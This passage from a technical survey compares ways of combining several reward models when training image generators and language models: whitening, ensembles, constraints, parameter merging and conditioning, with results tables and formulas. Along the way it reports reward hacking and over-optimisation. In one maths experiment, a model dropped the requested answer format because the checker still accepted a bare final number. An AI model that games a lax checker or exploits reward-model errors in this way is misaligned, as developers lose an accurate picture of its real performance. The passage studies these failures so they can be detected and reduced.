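with the plus sign for the heavier reward. The lighter reward gets a negative weight exactly when

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

With weights of 1.0 and 0.3 this limit is $0.6/1.09$, or 0.55. The formula gives the following weights at different correlations.

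| Correlation | Heavier reward | Lighter reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.27 | −0.30 |
| 0.98 | 2.94 | −2.01 |

The first term in the formula applies to what the two rewards share, and the second applies to the difference between them. When the rewards are nearly identical, that difference is tiny, and whitening scales it up until it has the same variance as the shared part. The largest advantages then go to samples that score well on the reward with the larger weight and badly on the one with the smaller weight. If the weights are equal, the second term is zero and whitening doesn't change the ranking.

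### Results of whitening

Olaleye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call external tools with two, three and four rewards. They weighted accuracy at 1.0, format at 0.5, length at 0.3 and structure at 0.2. The training reward in the table is the weighted total averaged over the run, so it is only comparable between methods trained with the same number of rewards.

| Rewards | Measure | Summing rewards | GDPO | WAS-PO |
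|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Training reward | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Held-out accuracy | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | Training reward | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
| 3 | Held-out accuracy | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | Training reward | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
| 4 | Held-out accuracy | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO had a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven seeds with three rewards and in all three seeds with four. But its accuracy on new prompts was slightly lower with three rewards, a difference that could be chance, and 0.03 lower with four, where only two seeds have held-out scores.

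Even the gain in training reward may have little to do with whitening. WAS-PO also normalises each reward across the whole batch, while GDPO does so within each prompt's group. Olaleye and colleagues tested these changes separately only with two rewards, where WAS-PO did worse. The rewards were also unusual because format, length and structure counted as zero whenever accuracy was zero, which made them partly copies of the accuracy reward.

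The sign reversal did occur on school mathematics problems. The weights were 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.3 for stating it in the requested format, and the format reward again required a correct answer. Early in training the correlation was about 0.98, far above the limit of 0.55. Under WAS-PO the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. GDPO raised both to 0.86. The program that checked answers accepted the last number in the text if it found no formatted answer, so the model could drop the format and still be marked correct.

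The reversal persisted because WAS-PO uses a slow running average of the correlations. As the format reward fell, the true correlation dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, but the running average could hardly have dropped below 0.55 before step 58.

### Preference models with a common ancestor

No one has reported a test of WAS-PO on an image generator, but the sign condition applies to any rewards. Suppose a developer gives HPS-v2.1 a weight of 1.0 and the CLIP score a weight of 0.3 to help keep images faithful to the prompt. If the correlation between the two scores exceeds 0.55, whitening makes the CLIP score's effective weight negative. Among images with equal HPS-v2.1 scores, the generator would then learn to prefer those with lower CLIP scores.

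Their common origin in CLIP makes a high correlation plausible, but the figure depends on whether one measures it across a batch or within a group. A prompt that is easy to illustrate may raise every score for all its images. That increases the correlation across a batch, which WAS-PO uses, but not the correlation within a group, which determines the overlap when advantages are summed. Olaleye and colleagues suggest recording the rewards for a few dozen steps and calculating the whitened weights before training, though they haven't tested this check.

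They also advise developers to merge near-duplicate reward models or leave them unwhitened. In the example with four rewards, a developer could average the three CLIP-based advantages and give the average a weight of 1. Each of those three scores would then correlate at 0.60 with the final advantage, and the text reward at 0.75. Averaging needs no matrix inversion and can't reverse a reward. However, it obscures the CLIP score's separate information about the prompt, so a developer who needs that information should keep the CLIP score separate.

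### Lowering the score where models disagree

Studies of language models have tested more cautious ways to combine reward models that all predict the same thing. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three formulas for $K$ such models:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean:}\quad & \bar r = \tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k r^k\\
\text{worst case:}\quad & \min_k r^k\\
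\text{uncertainty-weighted:}\quad & \bar r - \lambda\,\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k (r^k-\bar r)^2
\end{aligned}$$

A model that overrates an answer raises the mean. The error doesn't affect the minimum as long as at least one other model scores the answer correctly, and the uncertainty-weighted formula subtracts a penalty for the disagreement between models.

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training comparisons. In some experiments, they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious formulas didn't.

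With reinforcement learning, those formulas reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty to stop it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached less favourable conclusions using real human preferences. The formulas performed similarly, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum worse overall. How the reward models differed mattered more. For summaries of Reddit posts, picking the candidate with the highest mean score from five reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the original generator's output in 90% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds, and averaged 85.3% for a single model.

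Even the more varied ensembles failed where all their members made the same error. In dialogue, for example, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. *Reward-Instruct* (2025), which trains an image generator on a weighted sum of rewards, instead explicitly assumes that the reward models agree on good images and that their artefacts are random and not shared.

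Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output heads performed about as well as three separate models. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small added weight matrices (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than linear heads. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) avoids an ensemble by training a single reward model to fit the preference data while giving low scores to a policy trained to get high ones.

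### Disagreement between different goals

Taking the minimum requires scores on a common scale. With raw scores, the minimum would always be the HPS-v2.1 score, which is about 0.3, because PickScore gives about 22. Even two versions of one preference model can have incompatible zero points, because training on pairs fixes only the difference between the scores of two samples for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a term that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. In image training, normalising within the group would serve the same purpose, but the minimum of several advantages is usually negative, so the developer has to centre the results again.

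Putting rewards on a common scale doesn't make their goals interchangeable. The models in an ensemble measure the same thing and should give the same score, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Text accuracy and preference are different goals, so their scores can disagree even when both are right.

In the group with text scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the minimum of each image's two advantages is −1.34, 0, −0.45 and −1.41. This ranks the second image first, although half its text is wrong, and the only image with fully correct text third. The uncertainty-weighted formula with $\lambda=0.5$ gives the same order. Both formulas favour images without a weak score. This suits a developer who wants balance, but the formulas don't show whether a reward model has erred. A penalty for disagreement makes more sense among several preference models. The developer can then add their combined score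 to the text reward.

Image researchers have started to use disagreement in this narrower way. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) trains a system that designs image-generation pipelines, not the generator inside them. Its reward models each learn from a different split of the data. The reward is the mean of their scores if the standard deviation is below a threshold, and zero otherwise. This discourages uncertain designs only if scores are normally positive, because zero is higher than a negative score.

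*GARDO* (2025), which works directly on diffusion models, uses uncertainty to choose which samples receive the KL penalty, rather than to lower their reward. This lets the model move further from its starting point on the other samples. It also raises the rewards of high-quality samples that add diversity. With text accuracy as the reward, its results show better image quality and diversity than Flow-GRPO. Both changes may contribute to this, but neither combines several reward models.

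The POCA experiments come closest to testing the minimum on a diffusion model. They include the harmonic mean, which, like the minimum, penalises a weak score. It led to somewhat more accurate text than the equally weighted sum.

### Holding a reward at a threshold

Some goals have a natural stopping point. A developer may want text accuracy to average at least 0.9 and, beyond that, the most attractive images possible. Constrained training finds the necessary weight during the run. If $J_i$ is the average of the constrained reward and $\theta_i$ its threshold, the method maximises the main objective plus $\mu_i(J_i-\theta_i)$ and adjusts the multiplier $\mu_i$ as it goes:

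$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu_i + \eta(\theta_i - J_i)\big).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 2, an average text accuracy of 0.80 raises the multiplier by 0.2 at each update. An accuracy of 0.95 lowers it by 0.1. If accuracy stays there, the multiplier eventually reaches zero, and the text reward has no effect until accuracy falls below 0.9 again.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used thresholds to counter over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. When they trained on either reward alone, an average of other text measures rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which this average peaked a proxy point.

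The best joint values for the two rewards differed from their individual proxy points, which the paper attributes to the correlation between the rewards. A safe ceiling for HPS-v2.1 found by training on that reward alone might therefore be wrong once PickScore is added.

A reward with a minimum level can still rise past its proxy point, because training on another reward may raise it too. One of Moskovitz and colleagues' variants therefore requires each reward to equal its threshold. If a reward rises too high, its multiplier can become negative and push it back down. They report that constraints improved the evaluation scores.

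With constraints, the objective is still a weighted sum at any moment. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) formulates this sum for language models, with fixed weights on ordinary goals and learned multipliers on strict ones. Constraints therefore can't rank an image from a dent in the Pareto front first in its group. They also apply to averages, so nine images with perfect text and one with gibberish can meet a required average text score of 0.9. The training code has to compare the threshold with raw scores, because advantages average zero in every group however good or bad the images are.

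*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) applies average constraints to diffusion models, using the same kind of multipliers. It describes earlier methods that retrain the denoising network for each new set of multipliers. These methods train by matching the data's noise structure, not by policy gradients on several reward models. In reward training for images, PG-OT's agent takes a similar but cruder approach, removing a reward model altogether once the pictures show that model's typical faults.

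Setting thresholds to prevent over-optimisation also requires an outside measure. Moskovitz and colleagues set them either by fitting a surface to results from several complete runs or by searching within a single run, checking the evaluation score repeatedly. If the developer of an image generator chose thresholds using human ratings or DeQA, that measure would become part of the training signal, and the developer would need a different one to detect over-optimisation.

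## Can the balance between rewards be chosen after training?

A generator trained on a weighted sum of rewards keeps the balance that those weights produced. If its pictures turn out too glossy, the developer has to change the weights and train again. Some methods let the developer choose the balance after training. Parameter merging trains one model per reward and averages their parameters. Conditioning trains a single model that takes the reward weights as an input. Denoising-time combination also uses one model per reward, but mixes their predictions at every step of generation.

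### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed merging as a cheap substitute for training many models on different weighted sums. Starting from one pre-trained network, they train a separate copy on each reward, which gives parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$. For any non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, the merged model is

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\,\theta_i .$$

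Trying a new balance takes only an average and some test images.

The copies must share their starting point. Two networks trained from scratch can store the same feature in different neurons, and averaging them usually destroys both. Copies of one pre-trained network tend to stay close enough to average. The method relies on a property called linear mode connectivity, which for every reward $R_k$ requires

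$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

The merged model's score must be at least as high as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. Rame and colleagues call this a working hypothesis. They prove that it holds approximately, but only for a simplified case where the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters.

Their image test used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic scorers, one trained on photographs from the AVA dataset and the other, cafe, on real-life and manga images. For each scorer, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the higher-scoring half of 10,000 generated images. Merging the copies gave a better trade-off between the two scores than training on weighted sums of them. Mixing 10% or 20% of the cafe model into the AVA model even improved the AVA score. But both scores were training rewards,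 and the copies learned from a fixed set of images rather than from new ones generated during training.

### Merging more than once

*MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested merging small LoRA adapters trained with Flow-GRPO, rather than whole networks. The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev. VILA, the aesthetic score, was not a training reward here.

| Version | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy | VILA |
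|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 22.01 | 0.573 | 6.629 |
| Trained on GenEval | 0.90 | 22.06 | 0.692 | 6.661 |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.70 | 23.57 | 0.723 | 5.514 |
| Trained on text accuracy | 0.68 | 22.00 | 0.971 | 6.591 |
| Rewarded soup, equal weights | 0.77 | 22.50 | 0.868 | 6.650 |
| Joint training, one reward per prompt set | 0.88 | 22.03 | 0.932 | 6.513 |
| Joint training, PickScore added to the others | 0.88 | 22.11 | 0.952 | 6.534 |
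| MapReduce LoRA | 0.89 | 22.95 | 0.957 | 6.572 |

Linear mode connectivity roughly holds here. The soup scores 0.868 on text accuracy, above the three adapters' average of 0.795, and 22.50 on PickScore, just below their average of 22.54. But this test is easy to pass when two of the three adapters barely affect a reward. The soup keeps only about a third of the PickScore gain, as expected from applying the PickScore adapter at a third of its strength.

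MapReduce LoRA repeats the process to recover the lost gains:

1. Train one adapter per reward, each for a limited number of steps.
2. Average the adapters and add the result permanently to the base model.
3. Start new adapters from this merged model and go back to step 1.

The main runs used four rounds. The soup in the table comes from the first round, so it had 5,200 training steps in total, compared with 17,450 for MapReduce LoRA. In a separate test with the number of steps held fixed, ten merges beat a single merge by 11.8% on GenEval, 1.6% on PickScore and 10.7% on text accuracy, so repeated merging itself helps.

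It is less certain that merging beats joint training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a joint run that gave each image only the reward assigned to its prompt set slightly beat MapReduce LoRA on GenEval and text accuracy, but had a lower PickScore (22.07 against 22.55). The other joint run averaged the raw scores and hardly improved on the original Stable Diffusion 3.5. Neither run normalised the advantages for each reward separately and then summed them for the same image, so the experiment doesn't compare merging with that method.

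Repeated merging also narrows the user's choice, because setting a reward's weight to zero no longer removes its influence. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, applying only the PickScore adapter gives a text accuracy of 0.716 after one round and 0.850 after three, because by then the base model already contains the earlier text training. Most users would welcome the higher accuracy.

### Giving the model the weights as an input

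*ParetoSlider* replaces the separate adapters with one model that receives reward weights $\omega$ along with the prompt. A small network turns these weights into a signal. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the signal enters both the model's noise-level input and its internal blocks.

During training, each group of images gets its own random weights, drawn uniformly from all non-negative weights that add up to 1 (a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1). Such a draw almost never gives one reward all the weight, so with a fixed probability the method replaces the draw with weights that use only one reward or, if there are more than two rewards, a mix of just two.

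The generator then makes a group of images with that prompt and those weights, and the method normalises each reward within the group. Training uses DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that adds noise to the finished images and trains on the velocity prediction instead of the probability of each denoising step. With $A_m$ the advantage for reward $m$, the loss for an image is

$$\rho_m = \tfrac12+\tfrac12\operatorname{clip}\!\big(\tfrac{A_m}{5},-1,1\big),\qquad
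\mathcal L=\sum_m\omega_m\Big[\rho_m\lVert v_+-v\rVert^2+(1-\rho_m)\lVert v_--v\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $v$ is the correct velocity for the noised image. The prediction $v_+$ is the old model's output shifted towards the current model's, and $v_-$ is the old model's output shifted the same distance the opposite way. A positive advantage gives $v_+$ more weight, which pulls the current model towards that image.

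In the paper's settings, this amounts to a weighted sum of advantages, although the paper describes it as combining losses rather than rewards. The loss is linear in $\rho_m$, and the clipping never takes effect because an advantage in a group of 24 can't exceed $\sqrt{23}$, or about 4.8. Unlike in DanceGRPO's rule, the weights change from group to group and the model receives them as input.

The paper compares the result with separately trained models by measuring hypervolume. This is the area of the reward plot that a method's results match or beat, after both scores are rescaled from 0 to 1. One test trades photorealism against a sketch style, and the other trades following an editing instruction against preserving the original picture. The scores come from evaluators that did not supply the rewards in this stage of training.

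| Method | Photorealism and sketch | Image editing |
|---|---|---|
| *ParetoSlider*, one model | 0.870 | 0.574 |
| Five models with fixed weights | 0.435 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten prompts | 0.827 | 0.459 |
| Varying the strength of text guidance | not tested | 0.561 |

The conditioned model beats the five fixed ones in both tests, but the large gap in the first is due as much to the fixed models doing badly as to the conditioned model doing well. A model trained for one set of weights should be able to do at least as well at those weights as a model that has to cover them all. Instead, three of the five fixed models were dominated by other results, and the images tended to collapse towards one style. Summing raw rewards in the fixed runs may have contributed to these poor results. An ablation casts some doubt on this explanation, since a conditioned model that combined the rewards earlier covered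 a similar range, though less evenly.

Rewriting the prompt worked almost as well as conditioning in the style test, which is unsurprising because users can ask for a sketch. Adjusting text guidance did almost as well in editing. Conditioning looks more useful for balances that are hard to describe in a prompt, such as the one between PickScore and text accuracy, but these experiments don't test that pair.

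### Mixing the models at each denoising step

If the developer already has one model per reward, generation can use all of them. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine the models' probability distributions for the next, cleaner image. Suppose model $i$ predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the combined distribution is proportional to $\prod_i p_i(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)^{w_i}$, which is again a Gaussian:

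$$\sigma_w^2=\Big(\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad
\mu_w=\sigma_w^2\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i .$$

The sampler draws the next image from this distribution, runs every model on it and repeats. If the variances are equal, $\mu_w$ is the weighted average of the predicted means.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this step is optimal for the weighted reward under several assumptions:

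- All the models start from the same pre-trained model and have the same KL weight, $\lambda$.
- Each model is the exact optimum for its own reward under a "step-level" objective. This objective values a denoising step by the average reward that the pre-trained model would earn if it finished the image from there.
- Each optimal step is a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions.

The proof depends on the second assumption. Under the step-level objective, the best policy is the pre-trained one multiplied by $\exp(Q_i/\lambda)$, where $Q_i$ is that average reward. Because averaging is linear, the average for the weighted sum of rewards is $Q_w=\sum_i w_iQ_i$, and the product formula follows.

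Zhang and colleagues say that their method, unlike *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025), adds no approximation error. That claim holds only for the step-level objective. Ordinary KL-penalised training leads to a correction that depends on $\log\mathbb E[\exp(r/\lambda)]$, which is not additive across rewards. Cheng and colleagues replace it with $\mathbb E[r/\lambda]$ and count the difference as an error. The step-level objective is defined with that same average, so the approximation is part of the objective and isn't counted as an error. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models with DPOK, which doesn't use the step-level objective, so the proof doesn't cover their experiment.

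That experiment trained two versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5, one on ImageReward and one on a rescaled VILA score. It tested them on 25 prompts about coloured objects, with 32 images per prompt. Each cell gives the ImageReward score, then the VILA score.

| Weight on ImageReward | Rewarded soup | Step-level combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24, 0.37 | 0.40, 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.38, 0.04 | 0.61, 0.26 |
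| 0.8 | 0.65, −0.12 | 0.65, 0.02 |

The original model scored 0.22 and −0.15. Step-level combination matched or beat the soup on both scores at every weight, but both scores were also training rewards, so the gains may include over-optimisation.

The sampler also shifted the balance, because its noise setting was 0.8 for the ImageReward model and 1.0 for the VILA model. If the standard deviations follow that ratio, equal nominal weights give the ImageReward model 61% of the combined mean. The unequal settings also ruled out a comparison with Diffusion Blend, which requires equal variances.

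Averaging predictions could still plausibly do better than the soup, which averages parameters. A network's output changes almost linearly for small changes in its parameters, so the two methods give nearly the same result when the models are close together. The results differ more as training moves the models further from their shared starting point. In image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that averaging predictions did better than averaging parameters but took twice as much computation to run.

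### What the flexibility costs

| Method | Training runs for $K$ rewards | Models run per denoising step | How to change the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | $K$ | 1 | Average the parameters again |
| MapReduce LoRA | $K$ in each round | 1 | Average the last adapters again |
| *ParetoSlider* | 1 | 1 | Change the input weights |
| Step-level combination | $K$ | $K$ | Change the weights in the sampler |

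With two rewards, step-level combination took 10.14 seconds per image, compared with 5.08 for the soup. This is still much faster than using the reward models during generation, which took 122 to 185 seconds in the two methods that Zhang and colleagues list. Cheng and colleagues also offer a variant of their method that approximates the mixture without adding generation time.

Conditioning needs the fewest training runs, but adding a reward means training the model again. With merging or step-level combination, the developer can train one more model and leave the others unchanged. In MapReduce LoRA, adding rewards also slowed progress on the old ones. Reaching similar scores took 1.66 times as many steps with five rewards as with three.

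There is no common test of trade-off quality. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, mixing predictions did better than merging parameters once, but they did not test repeated merging or conditioning. *ParetoSlider* does not include merging or denoising-time combination among its baselines.

### Turning down a damaged reward

A model trained on a single reward can be over-optimised before it is mixed with others, because it lacks the restraint that other rewards might have provided. For example, the FLUX adapter for PickScore, which Chen and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, raised PickScore by 1.56 and the related preference score MPS from 12.37 to 12.76, but lowered VILA from 6.629 to 5.514. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, where they used a small KL penalty for PickScore, VILA rose from 6.034 to 6.755, although the change of base model could also explain the difference.

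Merging repaired most of this damage. The three FLUX adapters average 6.26 on VILA, while the merged adapter scores 6.65, slightly above the original model. But merging also loses two thirds of the PickScore gain. The PickScore adapter alone might have recovered just as well at a third of its strength, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

As with ensembles of reward models, averaging offers less protection against a shared fault. If training on HPS-v2.1 and training on PickScore both make pictures glossy, the developer needs the original model in the mixture as well. Cheng and colleagues provide this control by blending the predicted direction of a trained model, $f_r$, with that of the pre-trained one:

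$$f = (1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{pre}}+\lambda f_r .$$

The user sets $\lambda$ in this formula, which approximates training with the KL weight divided by $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 therefore acts like making the KL penalty five times as strong, without further training.

MapReduce LoRA makes damage from early rounds harder to undo, because each merge becomes part of the base model. The KL penalty is then measured from the merged model, so it no longer limits the distance from the original model. A developer who keeps the earlier checkpoints can go back to one, but loses the later training.

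The user of a conditioned model can lower the weight of a suspect reward, but the model uses the same parameters for every balance. *ParetoSlider* warns that one badly specified reward can distort the whole trade-off, for instance if a sketch reward responds to greyscale pictures. Its training also forces some extreme weightings, including groups in which that reward is the only signal. Changing the weights helps only if the fault is confined to some settings, and the user needs to look at the images or use a held-out measure to find out which.

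## Does joint training reduce over-optimisation of a single reward model?

Adding a second reward model usually improves whatever the second model measures. For example, training FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone makes it worse at following prompts, and adding the CLIP score improves it again. Several experiments find this kind of improvement, but it doesn't show that the generator has stopped exploiting the errors of HPS-v2.1. To show that, the jointly trained model would have to do better than one trained on HPS-v2.1 alone on a measure that resembles neither reward, and not merely because it had learned less from HPS-v2.1. The evidence for this is thin and partly contradictory.

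### Detecting over-optimisation

Researchers usually check for over-optimisation with a held-out measure, but many of these measures are closely related to the training reward. If HPS-v2.1 overrates glossy pictures because of a quirk in CLIP or in the way people choose between images, PickScore may overrate them too, because it is also built on CLIP and trained on people's choices. In the MapReduce LoRA experiments, the FLUX model trained only on PickScore dropped in VILA, but someone who checked it only with MPS, a score related to PickScore, would have missed the drop.

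A rise in a related score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures improved. A fall is better evidence that they got worse, because the score's similarity to the training rewards should have raised it.

GenEval has less in common with a preference model, but an oily sheen on an image doesn't change its score as long as its detector still finds the objects.

Human raters can notice both a missing object and an oily sheen, but many studies ask them to compare a trained generator with the untrained one. Xue and colleagues tested FLUX this way on 240 prompts, and the artists who rated the images preferred those made after training. This comparison doesn't show whether training with two rewards works better than training with one.

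Ba and colleagues propose two measures that count images instead of averaging their scores. The joint domination rate (JDR) is the share of images that beat the untrained generator's image on every reward. The joint collapse rate (JCR) is the share that lose on every reward:

$$\mathrm{JDR}_K=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[\mathbf R_i\succ\mathbf R_{i,b}\big],\qquad
\mathrm{JCR}_K=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[\mathbf R_{i,b}\succ\mathbf R_i\big].$$

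Here $\mathbf R_i$ lists the $K$ reward scores of image $i$, $\mathbf R_{i,b}$ lists those of the baseline image, and $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\succ$ denotes Pareto dominance, which allows ties on some rewards.

A model's average score can rise even when most of its images get slightly worse, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. When Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on the CLIP score alone, its average HPS rose from 0.2856 to 0.2915, but only 46.81% of its images scored higher on HPS than the original model's. When they trained it on HP, one of their own preference models, average HPS fell to 0.2809, although 57.29% of the images improved.

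JDR ignores the size of each change, so a tiny gain counts as much as a large one. Its chance level also depends on how closely the rewards agree. It would be 6% for four unrelated rewards and 50% for four identical ones. A JDR of 13% therefore means little without a comparison on the same set of rewards. If all the reward models share a fault, exploiting it also raises JDR.

The comparison between single-reward and joint training is also uneven. When the evaluation counts four rewards, a generator trained on one of them is scored on three it wasn't trained on, while the joint generator was trained on all four. This gives joint training an advantage that doesn't depend on the quality of its outputs.

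### Damage from a single reward

The damage from a single reward can appear late in training. In a CLIP-only run by Ba and colleagues, the CLIP score had risen by 3.40% at step 200, while the preference scores HPS and HP had fallen by 0.08% and 0.05%. By step 400, the CLIP score was up by 7.27%, but HPS was down by 2.78% and HP by 4.38%. Most of the HP loss came between steps 300 and 400, when HP fell by 3.4 percentage points and the CLIP score rose by 0.7.

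The percentages look small because these scores vary within a narrow range. In the CLIP-only run, HPS fell by 2.78% from 0.26, a drop of about 0.007. That is about half the 0.014 gain from training directly on HPS in the same paper's main results.

ICT, the paper's other reward for how well an image matches its prompt, rose by 6.16% over the same 400 steps. If Ba and colleagues had used ICT as their only held-out measure, the run would have looked successful.

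Training on a reward that checks facts can do more visible harm. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained a generator on GenEval alone, and it often drew the right objects with little or no background. GenEval gives no credit for a background, so leaving it out doesn't lower the score. With preference rewards, the generator instead settled into the same few styles, colours and layouts. Lyu and colleagues likewise cite the risk of overfitting to one objective as a reason to train on several.

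Training on a single reward doesn't always cause such damage. In the MapReduce LoRA experiments, training FLUX on text accuracy alone left PickScore and VILA almost unchanged. Adding a preference model to that run could have made the pictures more attractive, but it would have had little measured damage to prevent.

### HPS-v2.1 with and without the CLIP score

Xue and colleagues compared training on one reward model with training on two, using both Stable Diffusion v1.4 and FLUX. In the joint runs, they summed the advantages from the two reward models. They did not train on PickScore or GenEval. PickScore is on a smaller scale here, so 0.22 corresponds to about 22 elsewhere.

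| Generator and training reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, before | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
| FLUX, before | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

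Training FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone made it clearly worse at following prompts. GenEval fell by about ten points, and the CLIP score also fell. With both rewards, GenEval and the CLIP score ended higher than they started.

This damage did not show up in PickScore. In the HPS-only run, PickScore rose to 0.230, its highest value in the experiment, while GenEval dropped to its lowest value for FLUX. A developer using PickScore as the held-out measure would have chosen the HPS-only model.

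Stable Diffusion v1.4 shows no such damage. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised all four scores. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward raised the CLIP score but lowered HPS-v2.1, and left GenEval almost unchanged (0.522, compared with 0.521 for HPS-v2.1 alone).

The older generator may have done better because it had more room to improve. Ba and colleagues point out that several rewards can rise together while a generator is far from the best trade-off, and that conflicts become unavoidable only near it. Stable Diffusion gained 0.126 on HPS-v2.1 without losing prompt accuracy, while FLUX gained only 0.068 and its prompt accuracy fell considerably. The size of the HPS-v2.1 gain is therefore a poor guide to how much damage to expect in a different generator.

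GenEval is a held-out measure in these runs, but it is similar to the reward that Xue and colleagues added, the CLIP score. The CLIP score rises when an image matches its prompt, and GenEval checks whether the image contains the objects its prompt mentions. PickScore is closer to HPS-v2.1, and on both generators it was slightly lower with two rewards than with one. Each held-out measure thus tended to follow the training reward it most resembles, as one would expect if the generator had simply become better at the added task.

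None of the four scores directly measures the oily look that motivated the second reward, so the only evidence on it is still a selected set of pictures. Xue and colleagues also show that different random seeds tend to produce similar pictures after training, a loss of variety that the scores don't measure. They don't compare how much variety remains after training with one reward and with two.

### Stopping the single-reward run earlier

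When Xue and colleagues added the CLIP score to the FLUX training, the generator gained a second goal but made less progress on the original one. HPS-v2.1 rose by 0.039 instead of 0.068, or 57% as much. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone and stopping sooner would presumably reach the same 0.343, and might also do less damage. The DanceGRPO paper reports no such model, so its table doesn't separate the effect of the CLIP score from that of milder training.

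A rough calculation indicates how much the missing model matters. If GenEval fell in proportion to the rise in HPS-v2.1, an HPS-only run stopped at an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.343 would score about 0.60 on GenEval. If all the damage came late in training, as most of it did in the CLIP-only run, the GenEval score would still be near the original 0.66. The joint run scored 0.687, higher than either estimate. Stopping early would match that only if GenEval rose during HPS-only training before it fell.

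The CLIP score therefore probably improved prompt accuracy more than early stopping could have, but prompt accuracy is what the CLIP score measures. The same calculation is impossible for the oily look, because nobody measured it. An HPS-only model stopped at 0.343 might look just as natural as the joint one.

Comparing joint and single-reward runs can be misleading if they raise the reward by different amounts, as the MapReduce LoRA experiments show. Training FLUX on PickScore alone lowered VILA, and this drop almost disappeared in a joint run that combined PickScore with two other rewards. However, the joint run avoided over-optimising PickScore largely because it barely optimised it, raising PickScore by only 0.10 points, compared with 1.56 in the single-reward run.

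### A repeat with more held-out measures

Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MixGRPO*, repeated the comparison on FLUX, rerunning DanceGRPO alongside their own method and evaluating both with three held-out scores. Two of these scores, the BLIP-based ImageReward and the vision-language model UnifiedReward, are less closely related to HPS-v2.1 than PickScore is. MixGRPO adds random noise only within a short window of denoising steps, four out of 25 by default, and trains only on those steps. The window moves towards the finished image as training proceeds.

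| Training method and reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before this training | 0.313 | 0.388 | 0.227 | 1.088 | 3.370 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.367 | 0.349 | 0.227 | 1.141 | 3.270 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.228 | 1.314 | 3.377 |
| MixGRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.228 | 1.396 | 3.370 |
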